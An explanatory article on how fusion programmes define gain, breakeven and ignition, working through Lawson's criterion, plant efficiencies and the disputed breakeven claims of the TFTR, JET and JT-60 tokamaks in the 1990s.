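# Breakeven, ignition and gain: how fusion programmes have defined success

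## How fusion energy is counted: the definitions of gain, breakeven and ignition

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Since the 1950s, laboratories have tried to produce controlled fusion on Earth in the hope of generating electricity. They report their progress as gain, which is the energy that fusion released divided by the energy supplied to make it happen. A gain of one is called breakeven.

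Gain depends on where the "supplied" energy is measured. Energy passes from the electricity grid through lasers or heating equipment to the fuel, and much of it is lost on the way, so the input at the wall socket is far larger than the input at the fuel. With typical efficiencies, the same laser shot can correctly be said to have a gain of 1, 10 or about 1,100.

### The reaction and two ways to hold the fuel

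Most programmes plan to burn deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus, called an alpha particle, with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. It takes some 3.5 × 10¹⁷ reactions to release one megajoule, about enough to bring three litres of water to the boil.

Only the alpha particle's share of the fusion energy, one fifth, can help to keep the fuel hot. The alpha particle is electrically charged, so it collides with the surrounding fuel and heats it. The neutron has no charge and flies straight out. A power plant would catch the neutrons in a thick blanket around the fuel, where they would give up their energy as heat and make tritium from lithium.

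The fuel has to be very hot because nuclei repel one another and fuse only if they collide at high speed. In *Lawson's magic formula*, an article for the international fusion project ITER, Dooley (2013) puts the best range at 100 to 200 million degrees. At these temperatures the electrons separate from the nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma. Physicists usually give such temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 11.6 million degrees.

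Magnetic confinement uses strong magnetic fields to keep the plasma away from the walls, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Radio waves or beams of fast atoms heat the plasma for as long as it runs. The fuel is thin, around a million times less dense than air, and has to hold its heat for a comparatively long time. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (Xie, 2024) gives a density of 10¹⁹ to 10²² particles per cubic metre and a confinement time above a tenth of a second. Confinement time here is a measure of insulation, defined as the time the plasma would take to lose as much heat as it contains.

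Laser fusion, the main form of inertial confinement, is at the other extreme, with a density that Xie puts above 10³⁰ per cubic metre and a confinement time below ten billionths of a second. Lasers heat a small hollow pellet of fuel directly, or they heat the inside of a metal can around it (a hohlraum), which fills with X-rays that heat the pellet. The pellet's surface blasts outward and drives the rest of the shell inward. A hot spot forms at the centre and begins to fuse, and if all goes well the burn spreads into the cold, dense fuel around it before the fuel, held in place only by its own inertia, flies apart.

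### Lawson's calculation

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer in Britain's fusion programme, worked out how hard the task was. His colleagues were optimistic and, as Dooley tells it, he wanted to prove it to himself. His report was secret at first and came out in 1957. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reworks it step by step and is the source of most of the definitions and efficiencies below.

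Lawson considered two idealised cases. In one, the plasma runs steadily, heated only by its alpha particles, which all stay inside it. Even a perfectly insulated plasma loses energy, because electrons emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them (bremsstrahlung). The alpha heating and the X-ray losses both grow with the square of the density, so the balance between them depends only on temperature. For deuterium and tritium, the two are equal at 4.3 keV, about 50 million degrees, which is called the ideal ignition temperature. Below it, the plasma cools however well it is insulated. A real plasma has to be hotter still, because it also loses heat by conduction, which Lawson ignored.

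His other case is a pulse. Something heats the fuel instantly to a temperature T, holds it there for a time τ and then lets it cool. This time all the fusion products escape, so the outside source has to pay for everything: once to heat the fuel, and then continuously to make up for the X-rays. Dividing the fusion energy by that bill gives

Q_fuel = (⟨σv⟩ ε_F / 12T) ÷ (C_B / 3√T + 1/nτ)

where ⟨σv⟩ is the readiness of the nuclei to fuse at that temperature, ε_F is the 17.6 MeV from each reaction, C_B is a constant for the X-ray losses and n is the density of the fuel. Everything in the formula depends on temperature alone, except the last term. At a given temperature, then, the gain depends on density multiplied by time. The initial heating is a one-off cost, and either a longer burn or a denser, faster-burning fuel spreads it over more reactions. Ten times the density makes up for a tenth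 of the time. That is why physicists can put a magnetic machine and a laser on the same chart at all, though their densities differ by a factor of a hundred million or more.

Lawson considered a reactor "useful" if it produced at least as much usable energy as it consumed. The energy used to heat the plasma comes out again as heat, along with the energy from fusion, so a gain of R yields R + 1 units of heat for every unit of heating. Na (2020), in *Fusion Reactor Technology 2*, a university lecture on Lawson's 1957 paper, writes the condition as η(R + 1) > 1, where η is the efficiency of turning heat back into a usable form. Lawson took η to be one third, roughly the efficiency of a steam plant, so R had to be more than 2.

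The meaning of "the Lawson criterion" has since changed, and the term now generally refers to the conditions for ignition, which are much harder to reach than a gain of 2. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) revise their earlier wording and now prefer the plural "criteria", because temperature and the product of density and time are separate requirements. They also advise anyone who uses the term to say which goal the criteria are for.

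### Following one unit of electricity

Lawson's "useful" reactor had a perfect heating system, so all of the energy it fed back reached the plasma. Real heating systems lose some of that energy, and definitions of gain differ in how much of the loss they count.

Suppose a magnetic fusion plant draws one unit of electricity. With typical efficiencies, 0.7 units reach the plasma as heating, of which the fuel absorbs 0.63. If the plasma releases ten times the heating delivered to it, it produces 7 units of fusion energy. The fuel gain is this output divided by the 0.63 units the fuel absorbed, or about 11. The scientific gain, which physicists usually mean by plain Q, is the output divided by the 0.7 units that crossed the plasma boundary, or 10. The wall-plug gain is the output divided by the whole unit of electricity, or 7.

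The heating energy comes out again along with the fusion energy, so the plant has 7.7 units of heat. A steam turbine converts about 40% of that into 3.1 units of electricity. One unit goes back to run the heating and 2.1 go to the grid, so the engineering gain, which is net electricity sold divided by electricity fed back, is 2.1.

A laser plant with the same scientific gain looks very different. Wurzel and Hsu assume that its lasers turn a tenth of the electricity into light, and that the fuel absorbs only 0.9% of that light when it enters through a hohlraum.

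| For one unit of electricity drawn, at Q = 10 | Magnetic plant | Laser plant |
|---|---|---|
| Energy delivered to the plasma or target | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Energy the fuel absorbs | 0.63 | 0.0009 |
| Fusion energy released | 7 | 1 |
| Fuel gain | 11 | 1,100 |
| Scientific gain (Q) | 10 | 10 |
| Wall-plug gain | 7 | 1 |
| Electricity generated | 3.1 | 0.44 |
| Engineering gain | 2.1 | −0.56 |

The magnetic plant sells twice as much electricity as it feeds back, while the laser plant generates less than half of the electricity it needs. Fuel gain and scientific gain are so close in magnetic machines that researchers often do not specify which one they mean. In laser fusion they differ by a factor of a hundred, so readers can learn very little from a gain figure in a press release unless they know which one it refers to.

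In laser fusion, scientific gain is called target gain, the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that hits the target. Capsule gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy that the fuel capsule inside the target absorbs. Much of that absorbed energy blasts away the capsule's outer layer and never reaches the fuel, so capsule gain falls between target gain and fuel gain. Fuel gain has two definitions. Wurzel and Hsu divide by the energy of the imploding shell, while the standard laser definition divides by the total energy in the fuel just before it ignites.

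When gain is a ratio of powers, it also depends on when it is measured, because many experiments end before the plasma reaches a steady state. Suppose a tokamak receives 20 MW of heating, 5 MW of which is still warming up the plasma, and produces 15 MW of fusion power. Its Q is 15/20, or 0.75. One could argue for subtracting the 5 MW because it is needed only to heat the plasma up, not to keep it hot, which would make Q 15/15, or 1. Meade, in *Q, Break-even and the Lawson Diagram for Transient Fusion Plasmas*, finds both methods mathematically correct but points out that subtracting is confusing, because this plasma would truly break even, with 20 MW out for 20 MW in, only when the adjusted Q reached 1.33. For pulsed plasmas he recommends Lawson's own definition, which avoids the problem by dividing the total fusion energy in a pulse by the total heating energy.

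### From scientific breakeven to a working plant

The bookkeeping in the table fits into one line:

Q_eng = η_elec η_E (Q_sci + 1) − 1

Q_eng is the engineering gain and Q_sci is the scientific gain. η_E is the share of the recirculated electricity that reaches the plasma or target as heating, and η_elec is the share of the plant's heat that the turbines turn into electricity. The "+ 1" inside the bracket is the heating energy coming back out, and the "− 1" is the electricity the plant has to feed back to itself. If η_E is 1 and η_elec is one third, Q_eng is zero at Q_sci = 2, which matches Lawson's criterion.

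Engineering breakeven is the point where Q_eng is zero and the plant generates just enough electricity to run itself. For the magnetic plant, the product of the two efficiencies is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so Q + 1 must be 1/0.28 and Q must be about 2.6. For the laser plant, the product is 0.04, so Q + 1 must be 25 and Q must be 24. By the same formula, a plant that could recover and reuse nearly all of its energy could produce net electricity even with Q below one.

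A plant that only breaks even has no electricity to sell, so designers aim for a considerably higher gain. *Review of Heavy-Ion Inertial Fusion Physics* (2015) derives the usual goal by assuming that a plant feeds back at most a quarter of the electricity it generates and that its turbines are 40% efficient. At most a tenth of the energy released is then available to run the driver (the laser or other device that delivers energy to the target), so the gain multiplied by the driver's efficiency has to be more than 10. A laser with an efficiency of 10% therefore needs a gain of about 100. Wurzel and Hsu apply the same rule to magnetic plants, where they expect a heating efficiency above 50%. Using 50% as a conservative value gives a required gain of about 20.

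| Milestone | Q for a magnetic plant | Q for a laser plant |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific breakeven | 1 | 1 |
| Wall-plug gain of one | 1.4 | 10 |
| Engineering breakeven | 2.6 | 24 |
| Rule of thumb for a practical plant | about 20 | about 100 |

The figure in the last row is less firm than the others. It depends on the plant's cost and the value of its electricity, as Wurzel and Hsu acknowledge, and also on the efficiency of the driver, the equipment that delivers energy to the target. The heavy-ion review, which covers firing beams of heavy atoms at the target instead of laser light, assumes a driver efficiency of 30 to 40%. That lowers the minimum gain to about 30, though 50 to 70 is preferable, without any improvement in the fusion itself.

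The formula underestimates the electricity a plant needs because it includes only the power that heats and sustains the plasma. *Plant efficiency* (2021), an analysis of how much electricity a fusion plant would itself consume, also lists the vacuum and gas-handling systems, pellet injectors, diagnostics, computers, and heating and air-conditioning for the buildings. Some of this load continues while the plant is idle for short maintenance. A magnetic plant at Q = 2.6 would therefore have to buy electricity in practice. A small correction in the other direction comes from the reactions that breed tritium in the blanket, which also release heat. Wurzel and Hsu estimate this extra heat at around 15% and include it in η_elec.

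Engineering gain has two easily confused definitions, which Xie compares. The first divides all the electricity a plant generates by the electricity it feeds back to itself, so breakeven is 1. The second, which Xie takes from a textbook by Freidberg, divides only the net electricity by that same amount, so breakeven is 0. A plant that generates four units and feeds one back has an engineering gain of 4 under the first definition and 3 under the second. Wurzel and Hsu's formula uses the second definition, as do all the engineering gains given here.

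Commercial breakeven is a further threshold beyond engineering breakeven, reached when electricity sales cover the full cost of the plant. It cannot be calculated from energies alone. *Isotope Production in Fusion Systems* (2025), for example, considers plants that would use their neutrons to make valuable isotopes as well as electricity, and counts the value of those isotopes as if it were extra power. On one set of assumptions, a plant that also made gold would break even at half the plasma gain needed by a plant selling only electricity.

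### Burning plasmas and ignition

As fusion power rises, alpha particles provide more of the plasma's heating. They carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so alpha heating is a fifth of the fusion power. Outside heating is by definition the fusion power divided by Q, so the two are equal when Q is 5. (Strictly, the fuel gain has to be 5, but the difference is slight in a magnetic machine.) Alphas provide a sixth of the heating at Q = 1 and two thirds at Q = 10. Physicists call a plasma that gets more than half its heating from alphas a burning plasma. The distinction matters to them because such a plasma largely sets its own temperature, which leaves operators with less control.

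Ignition occurs when heating from the alphas covers all the plasma's losses, so the operators can switch off the outside heating. In a steady plasma, Q is then infinite because its denominator, the outside heating power, is zero. If a plasma loses 100 MW and produces 250 MW of fusion power, the alphas supply 50 MW, outside heating must supply the other 50 MW, and Q is 5. At 400 MW of fusion power, the outside heating drops to 20 MW and Q is 20. At 500 MW, the plasma needs no outside heating, so doubling the fusion power has raised Q from 5 to infinity. The plant would still need electricity for its magnets, pumps and cooling, so its wall-plug gain would not be infinite.

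In a magnetic machine, ignition is much harder to reach than scientific breakeven. In Wurzel and Hsu's idealised plasma, breakeven in the fuel requires a density times confinement time of at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, and ignition requires 1.6 × 10²⁰, over six times as much. A power plant with a Q of 20 could operate between the two without igniting. No magnetic machine has ignited so far, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), a review of dense and inertially confined plasmas.

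In laser fusion, breakeven and ignition require nearly the same density times time. If radiation losses are ignored, the density times time that a plasma needs is inversely proportional to 0.2 + a/Q, where 0.2 is the alphas' share of the fusion energy and a is the share of the delivered energy that heats the fuel that has to burn. In a magnetic machine a is about 0.9, so the sum is 1.1 at breakeven and 0.2 at ignition. In a laser shot with a hohlraum a is only about 0.006, because the fuel absorbs little of the laser energy and only part of that reaches the hot spot. The sum is therefore 0.206 at breakeven and 0.2 at ignition, a difference of 3%.

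About nine kilojoules of each megajoule of laser light end up in the fuel, which must then release a megajoule of fusion energy to break even. Compression alone cannot produce that much. The hot spot has to ignite and the burn has to spread to the surrounding fuel, so a laser experiment that reaches scientific breakeven has in practice already ignited. In their first paper, Wurzel and Hsu said that a commercial fusion system does not require ignition. In their 2025 update, they limit this claim to certain approaches and add that laser plants probably do need ignition.

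But ignition cannot mean quite the same thing for a laser as for a tokamak. The laser pulse has ended by the time the fuel ignites, so there is no outside heating to switch off, and the target gain stays finite. In laser fusion the word has two main senses. In the self-heating sense, ignition means that fusion products heat the hot spot faster than it loses energy, and the burn spreads. Wurzel and Hsu adopt the test that, by the time neutron production peaks, alpha particles must have deposited at least 1.4 times as much energy in the hot spot as the heat it contains at that moment. In the yield sense, which a US committee adopted in 1997, ignition means a target gain above one.

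An experiment can meet Lawson's criterion for ignition without achieving ignition in the yield sense. *Quantum effects in plasmas* states that the National Ignition Facility, the large American laser, met Lawson's criterion in August 2021, and gives "Q = ∞" for the result. The target gain of that shot was about 0.7. The infinite value applies only to the hot spot, which no longer needed external heating, while target gain is the fusion energy from the whole shot divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. The facility achieved ignition in the yield sense sixteen months later.

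### The triple product

Gain is a poor guide to progress while it is very small, and many experiments run on plain deuterium and produce little fusion. In such cases, physicists often use the triple product, which is density times temperature times confinement time. It suits magnetic machines because density times temperature is essentially pressure. *Lawson Criterion*, a textbook section, explains that stability limits the pressure a magnetic field can hold, so a good figure of merit shows how much a machine achieves with the pressure it has. At the most favourable temperature, about 14 keV, a deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV seconds per cubic metre for a fuel gain of one, and 2.9 × 10²¹ for ignition.

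However, the triple product alone does not determine gain. Lawson found that a higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither can fully make up for the wrong temperature, because the nuclei fuse readily only within a certain range. Outside that range, an experiment can have a high triple product and a poor gain. Wurzel and Hsu give an example from MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that crushes a magnetised cylinder of fuel with an electric current. One shot had a triple product above 10²¹, which puts it at the line for a scientific gain of one on their chart of records. That line assumes a temperature of about 20 keV, but the MagLIF plasma was at 2.6 keV, below even Lawson's ideal ignition temperature.

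Very high temperatures can also make the triple product a misleading guide to gain. The American tokamak TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks because its ion temperatures exceeded 40 keV in 1996, but the European tokamak JET achieved the highest gain, in a 1997 shot that set no triple-product record. In laser fusion, the triple product stops rising with gain after ignition. A strong burn blows the fuel apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time, so the shots with the highest gains have lower triple products than weaker ones. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting the National Ignition Facility's triple products at the shot of August 2021.

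Leaving out temperature entirely is even more misleading. In February 1984, Physics Today ran the headline *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion*. The tokamak had reached the required product of density and confinement time, but it was far from breakeven because its plasma was not hot enough.

### Physics risk and the Kitty Hawk moment

Wurzel and Hsu give a reasonable defence of leaving losses in the lasers and power supplies out of scientific gain, though the omission can look like a way of hiding them. They draw the boundary at the wall of the vacuum vessel because everything inside it is plasma physics, including energy the fuel never absorbs, such as laser light that the target reflects or beams that pass through the plasma. Losses outside the vessel are engineering problems, and a better laser can reduce them without changing what happens in the target. On this view, scientific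 gain measures the remaining physics risk, meaning the chance that the plasma will not behave as a power plant needs it to. Fuel gain is less suitable for this because it leaves out some of the difficult physics.

The argument holds as long as people read Q in that way. A Q of one indicates that much of the plasma physics works, but not how close a device is to generating electricity. As the second table shows, a tokamak and a laser with the same Q of one are at quite different distances from that goal.

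Wurzel and Hsu regard a wall-plug gain of one, rather than scientific breakeven, as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. A machine at that point would still not generate enough electricity to run itself. With the efficiencies used above, a magnetic machine could produce 0.68 units of electricity from its heat for every unit it drew, and a laser machine 0.44. Existing machines are well below a wall-plug gain of one. In *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), the company Pacific Fusion divides fusion energy by the facility's total energy input for each shot, and gets about 0.03 for JET's record and 0.016 for a National Ignition Facility shot with a target gain of 2.4.

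## The breakeven tokamaks of the 1990s: TFTR, JET and JT-60

In the mid-1970s the United States, the European Community and Japan each set out to build a tokamak far larger than any before it. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and the Joint European Torus (JET) in Oxfordshire eventually ran on deuterium and tritium. Japan's JT-60 never used tritium.

None of the three tokamaks released as much fusion power as it received in heating, and the best measured ratio was a little over 0.6. The JET and JT-60 teams nevertheless published gains of 0.95, 1.05, 1.14 and 1.25, and the Japanese institute announced that it had reached breakeven. Both teams got these higher figures by calculating what a deuterium plasma would have produced with tritium in it, and by excluding from the input the heating power that was still raising the plasma's temperature.

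### What the machines were for

In *TFTR Twenty Year Perspective*, the Princeton physicist Dale Meade writes that the three projects shared the aim of demonstrating the "scientific feasibility" of magnetic fusion. ATC, an American tokamak of 1974, had produced about a tenth of a watt of fusion power at a gain of 0.0000003. TFTR was meant to reach about 10 MW at a gain of around one.

TFTR's official milestone was to produce 1 to 10 megajoules of fusion energy in a single pulse. The designers expected pulses of about a second, which implied 1 to 10 MW of fusion power and a gain of about one. But with enough heating, a pulse could meet the milestone at a much lower gain.

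JET had a broader objective. According to the JET Team's *Fusion energy production from a deuterium-tritium plasma in the JET tokamak* (1992), the aim set in 1975 was to obtain and study a plasma in conditions and dimensions approaching those of a reactor. In *The JET Project* (1975), a Commission of the European Communities brochure for non-specialists, the design team likewise explained that the machine had to be large enough for physicists to extrapolate from it to a reactor. Europhysics News (1975) reported that JET would start with hydrogen and move on to deuterium and tritium if the early results were encouraging.

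JET's design proposal, quoted in Meade's *Q, Break-even and the nτE Diagram for Transient Fusion Plasmas*, defined Q as the ratio of the total fusion power released to the "additional power", and breakeven as Q = 1. Additional power is heating supplied on top of the heat generated by the plasma's own electric current, for example by beams of fast atoms. The founding documents of TFTR and JT-60 used the same definition. Meade points out that Q in the JET and TFTR proposals meant the fusion power actually produced, and that the proposals did not discuss projecting it from other fuels.

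### The tritium results

TFTR ran on tritium from November 1993 to April 1997, when budget cuts closed it. Its fusion power peaked at 10.7 MW with about 40 MW of beam heating, for a Q of 0.27. It released up to 7.6 MJ in a single pulse, which met its official milestone even though its Q was about a quarter of the breakeven value.

JET first used tritium in 1991, but only a little, because fusion neutrons make the vessel radioactive and engineers were about to work inside it. Two pulses with about 11% tritium each produced a peak fusion power of about 1.7 MW, at a Q of 0.12. The main campaign came in 1997. *High Fusion Performance from Deuterium-Tritium Plasmas in JET* (Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues, 1998) describes eight high-power pulses, the best of which reached 16.1 MW. Beams supplied 22.3 MW of heating, radio waves supplied 3.1 MW, and the plasma current added a small amount, for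 a total input of 25.7 MW and a Q of 0.62.

JET's fusion power peaked briefly, staying above 10 MW for 0.7 seconds, according to Keilhacker and Watkins in *JET Experiments in Deuterium-Tritium*. Density, stored energy and fusion power all rose until an instability expelled energy from the plasma's edge. The heating then switched off to limit neutron production.

People usually quote JET's record as 0.67, but the highest ratio among the eight pulses Keilhacker and colleagues list is 0.64, from a 15.8 MW pulse about an hour before the record one. Navratil (2002), in a set of American slides, gives 0.61. Accounts that give 0.67 tend to divide 16 MW of fusion power by 24 MW of heating, but the record pulse received 25.7 MW. Keilhacker and Watkins give 24 MW as the input to a longer and much weaker pulse in the same campaign, so somebody may have confused the two. JET's figure is 0.95 after allowing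 for the heating that was still warming the plasma, so this allowance cannot explain the 0.67, although some accounts say it does.

Press reports also made it unclear what the ratio measured. After an earlier pulse produced 12.9 MW in September 1997, Physics World's *JET sets fusion record* (1997) described JET as "more than halfway to breakeven", and defined breakeven as the point where a reactor produces as much power as it receives. But JET's ratio, like any scientific gain, left out the electricity used by the magnets and the power lost in the heating equipment.

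### How the record pulse also gave 0.95

A plasma that is still warming up absorbs more power than it would need to stay as it is. Keilhacker and colleagues wanted a measure that allowed for this, and defined

Q_tot = P_fusion ÷ (P_thermal + P_rotation + P_fast − P_alpha)

P_fusion is the total fusion power. The next three terms are the plasma's losses. P_thermal is the heat that escapes from the bulk of the plasma through conduction, radiation and departing particles. P_rotation is the power lost from the rotation that the beams give the plasma. P_fast is the power lost when fast particles from the beams or radio-wave heating escape before slowing down and sharing their energy. P_alpha is the heating by alpha particles, which the team subtracts because the plasma supplies it. The denominator is therefore the outside power needed to keep the plasma in its current state. In a steady plasma,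 this equals the heating power the plasma absorbs, so Q_tot is practically the same as Q.

Q_tot peaked before the fusion power did, when the plasma was producing 14.2 MW. The bulk plasma was losing 13.2 MW, rotation and fast particles accounted for another 3.0 MW, and the alphas were supplying 1.6 MW, so holding the plasma steady would have taken about 14.6 MW of external power. Dividing the fusion power by this rounded figure gives 0.97, and the published value is 0.95 ± 0.17.

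The heating systems were delivering 25.7 MW, so the plain Q at that moment was 0.55. Nearly all of the difference comes from the roughly 10 MW that was raising the plasma's stored energy. Subtracting only that from the input would raise the ratio to about 0.92. The remaining corrections, such as the one for beam atoms that flew straight through the plasma, are small.

The error bar runs from 0.78 to 1.12 because it combines the uncertainties in the heating power (10%), the neutron count (8%) and the stored energy (5%). Even on this definition, the measurement was not precise enough to show whether the true value was above or below one.

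Keilhacker and colleagues also calculated a stricter version of the gain, counting only fusion from collisions between the hot nuclei of the plasma itself. This excluded the roughly 40% of fusion power that came from reactions involving fast particles, mostly from the beams, and gave an adjusted gain of 0.69 ± 0.19. They could also have used a more generous boundary by counting only the inner third of the plasma, where fusion released slightly more power per cubic metre than the plasma absorbed from outside (0.63 against 0.59 MW at the centre).

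Q_tot held roughly constant for 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, only about half the plasma's energy confinement time of about 0.9 seconds. A plasma has to last for several confinement times to be considered steady.

Keilhacker (1999), in *JET Deuterium-Tritium Results and their Implications*, reports a gain of 0.62, and an adjusted gain of 0.95 "if a similar plasma could be obtained in steady-state". Nobody had obtained one, and every high-power tritium pulse of this kind ended in an instability. Rimini, Andrew and colleagues concluded in *High DT Fusion Performance in ELM-Free H-Modes in JET* that it was impossible to deduce how the adjusted gain would have developed as the plasma approached a steady state.

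JET produced a steady plasma in the same campaign by running in a different regime, where small, regular bursts at the plasma's edge release pressure before it builds up. This plasma produced about 4 MW of fusion power for about four seconds, with a Q of 0.18, and its total fusion energy of 21.7 MJ was a record.

### Breakeven without tritium

JT-60 and its upgraded version, JT-60U, ran on deuterium without tritium, so the Japanese team had to calculate an equivalent gain. Deuterium nuclei fuse with each other, but much less readily than with tritium. To find the equivalent gain, physicists measure the neutrons from a deuterium plasma and calculate how much power the same plasma would have released if much of its fuel had been tritium.

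JET had made this conversion first, with a deuterium pulse from 1991. The JET Team reported that the plasma emitted about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons a second with 14.9 MW of beam heating. At 7.3 MeV of fusion energy per neutron, that is 50 kW of fusion power. Deuterium and tritium would release roughly 210 times as much, or about 10.6 MW. The JET Team's own estimate was about 11 MW, for a plasma with 60% tritium, the mixture that gives the most power.

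Dividing 11 MW of fusion power by 14.9 MW of heating gives a Q of about 0.74, but the JET Team published 1.14. They calculated separate gains for reactions within the hot plasma and reactions involving beam particles, then added them together. For the hot plasma, they divided the fusion power by the plasma's losses minus the alpha heating, which excluded the 6 MW that was raising the stored energy. They called the result "nominal". It also assumed that the new fuel mixture replaced the deuterium instantaneously. When they simulated a pulse with half the beams firing tritium, which JET could have done, the fusion power fell to 9.6 MW and the adjusted gain to 1.07. Without the adjustments, Q would have been 0.64.

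JT-60U reached an equivalent gain of 1.05 on 31 October 1996, according to *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 39* (1996), now published by the Japanese research organisation QST. JAERI, the institute that then ran the machine, was less reserved than the JET Team. Its *JT-60 Attains the Break-even Plasma Condition* (1997) reported that the researchers had achieved their target, a state in which fusion output "just balances the external heating input power" in a half-tritium plasma.

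The figures in that announcement suggest that the fusion power would have been less than the heating power. The plasma held about 11 megajoules and had a confinement time of about one second, so it was losing about 11 MW, while the heating was 17 MW. If the other 6 MW or so was mostly raising the stored energy, an adjusted gain of 1.05 corresponds to about 12 MW of fusion power and a plain equivalent gain of about 0.7. This rough estimate is close to the figure for JET's deuterium pulse.

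JT-60U's equivalent gain rose to 1.25 in 1998, and QST's *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 46* (1998) announced that this substantially exceeded JET's 1.14. A quarterly report on the experiments (QST, 1998) recorded 15 pulses with an equivalent gain above one. It attributed the improvement on 1996 to a plasma that was about 10% purer and held its heat about 10% better.

| Machine and year | Fuel | Fusion power | Plain Q | Adjusted gain |
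|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, 1991 | Deuterium, 11% tritium | 1.7 MW | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| JET, 1991 | Deuterium | 11 MW, calculated | 0.74, calculated | 1.14 |
| TFTR, 1994 | Deuterium and tritium | 10.7 MW | 0.27 | – |
| JT-60U, 1996 | Deuterium | about 12 MW, estimated | about 0.7, estimated | 1.05 |
| JET, 1997 | Deuterium and tritium | 16.1 MW | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| JT-60U, 1998 | Deuterium | – | – | 1.25 |

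### Testing the conversion

JET's 1997 campaign was a good test of the conversion because the team could run similar pulses with and without tritium. At the same stored energy, the ratio of fusion power with tritium to fusion power without it was within 10% of the expected 210, so the nuclear part of the calculation is sound.

JET's ordinary projections were also good on the separate question of whether a tritium plasma reaches the same stored energy in the first place. Simulations based on deuterium pulses had predicted 12.2 MW of fusion power for one combination of beams and radio waves, and the real pulse produced 12.9 MW with almost the same heating. With beams alone, the prediction was 9.2 MW from 19.1 MW of heating, and the machine produced 12.3 MW, though from 21.3 MW of heating.

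The right fuel mixture was hard to achieve because deuterium that had soaked into the walls during earlier pulses came back out. The first high-power pulse therefore contained only 26% tritium and made 8.7 MW. The team then had to run three to five preparatory pulses to load the walls with the right mix.

JET passed "breakeven" in deuterium in 1991, with a score of 1.14, but no tritium pulse matched that result. Keilhacker and colleagues estimate that the record tritium pulse of 1997 would score between 0.8 and 0.9 by a similar method, which is short of breakeven. JET had a rebuilt interior and more powerful beams by then, so this is not a clean comparison.

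The results at TFTR were worse. Its physicists had found a regime called enhanced reversed shear, in which the twist of the magnetic field lines near the centre of the plasma varies in the opposite direction from usual, and less heat leaks out. It worked well in deuterium, but Keilhacker and colleagues report that the improvement did not carry over to plasmas with tritium.

That makes JT-60U's equivalent gain of 1.25 less certain, because its records of 1996 and 1998 both came from reversed-shear plasmas. JET got better results with a related regime. The internal barriers to heat loss formed at about the same heating power in tritium as in deuterium, and the best such pulse produced 8.2 MW of fusion power. However, the team had to change how it ran the pulses, because tritium made the plasma's edge switch to a different state at lower power. JT-60U's figure is a reasonable calculation, but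 nobody has done the experiment with tritium, and the plasma might or might not have performed as calculated.

### The argument over the adjusted gain

Meade's 1997 paper discussed the other adjustment, which subtracts the power that is raising the plasma's stored energy. JET introduced this adjustment in 1990, replacing the definition in its own design proposal, and JT-60 also used it. TFTR, where Meade worked, continued to use the unadjusted ratio.

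He objected that the subtraction moves breakeven away from one, and in these machines the shift could be large. If a plasma receives 14.9 MW and stores 6 MW of it, as in JET's deuterium pulse, the adjusted gain has to reach 14.9/8.9, or 1.67, before the fusion power equals the heating power. At an adjusted gain of 1.14, the fusion power is still about a third below the heating power, even though the figure is above one. In one JT-60U pulse, more than half of the 32.7 MW of heating went into stored energy, and breakeven required an adjusted gain of 2.1. Because the threshold differs from pulse to pulse, a single line on a chart cannot mark breakeven for all of them.

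The choice of method affects the confinement time, and therefore the triple product, as well as the gain. It even changed which machine had the higher triple product. By the JET and JT-60 method, that JT-60U pulse had a triple product of 15.3 × 10²⁰ keV seconds per cubic metre, compared with 9.6 for a TFTR pulse. By TFTR's method, JT-60U had 5.0 and TFTR had 8.

Meade thought the plain ratio was the one that mattered for producing power, because it uses only quantities outside the plasma, namely what goes in and what comes out. For pulsed machines he preferred Lawson's energy-per-pulse definition, which also prevents anyone from choosing the moment in a pulse that gives the best result.

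The JET physicists also had a good case. Energy that warms a plasma is stored in it rather than lost, and a power plant running for hours would need to supply that energy only once. If the question is how well the plasma holds its heat compared with how fast it fuses, the warm-up energy should be left out. In the record pulse, for example, an instability began to increase the plasma's losses shortly before the end. Q_tot fell, as a measure of performance should, while plain Q kept rising to its peak of 0.62 even though the plasma was already deteriorating. When the large burst at the edge came, plain Q rose higher still, but Keilhacker and colleagues dismiss those values as meaningless.

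But the adjusted figure is partly a prediction. It describes the heating a plasma would need if it could hold steady, whereas the pressure in these plasmas kept building until the edge became unstable. Keilhacker and colleagues acknowledged that reaching a plain Q of one in such short-lived plasmas would take a significant improvement in performance, though a modest one would be enough if they could overcome the instabilities. Q_tot is useful for comparing plasmas, but it does not show whether a machine broke even. JET reached a plain Q of 0.62, and JT-60U produced almost no fusion power because it had no tritium.

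### JET's energy records

When JET returned to tritium in the 2020s, EUROfusion, the European research consortium, emphasised the energy produced. It announced 59 megajoules from a pulse in December 2021 and 69 megajoules from one in October 2023. Both pulses lasted about five seconds, and their Q was 0.33 and 0.37 respectively.

This result is best compared with JET's steady pulse of 1997, which produced 21.7 megajoules at a Q of 0.18. JET had since roughly doubled its gain and tripled its energy output. The Q of 0.62 reached in 1997 was higher, but it was the peak of a pulse that was about to collapse.

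JET's 2021 and 2023 campaigns were a rehearsal for ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, rather than an attempt at breakeven. In 1997 about 30% of the tritium put into JET stayed there, much of it in films of carbon worn off the wall tiles, and Keilhacker warned that the same behaviour in ITER would trap an unacceptable amount. JET's engineers later replaced the carbon with beryllium and tungsten, the metals then planned for ITER. The 2021 campaign tested whether a plasma facing those metals could sustain high fusion power with tritium, and whether physicists could predict the result. The 2023 campaign continued that work shortly before JET closed.

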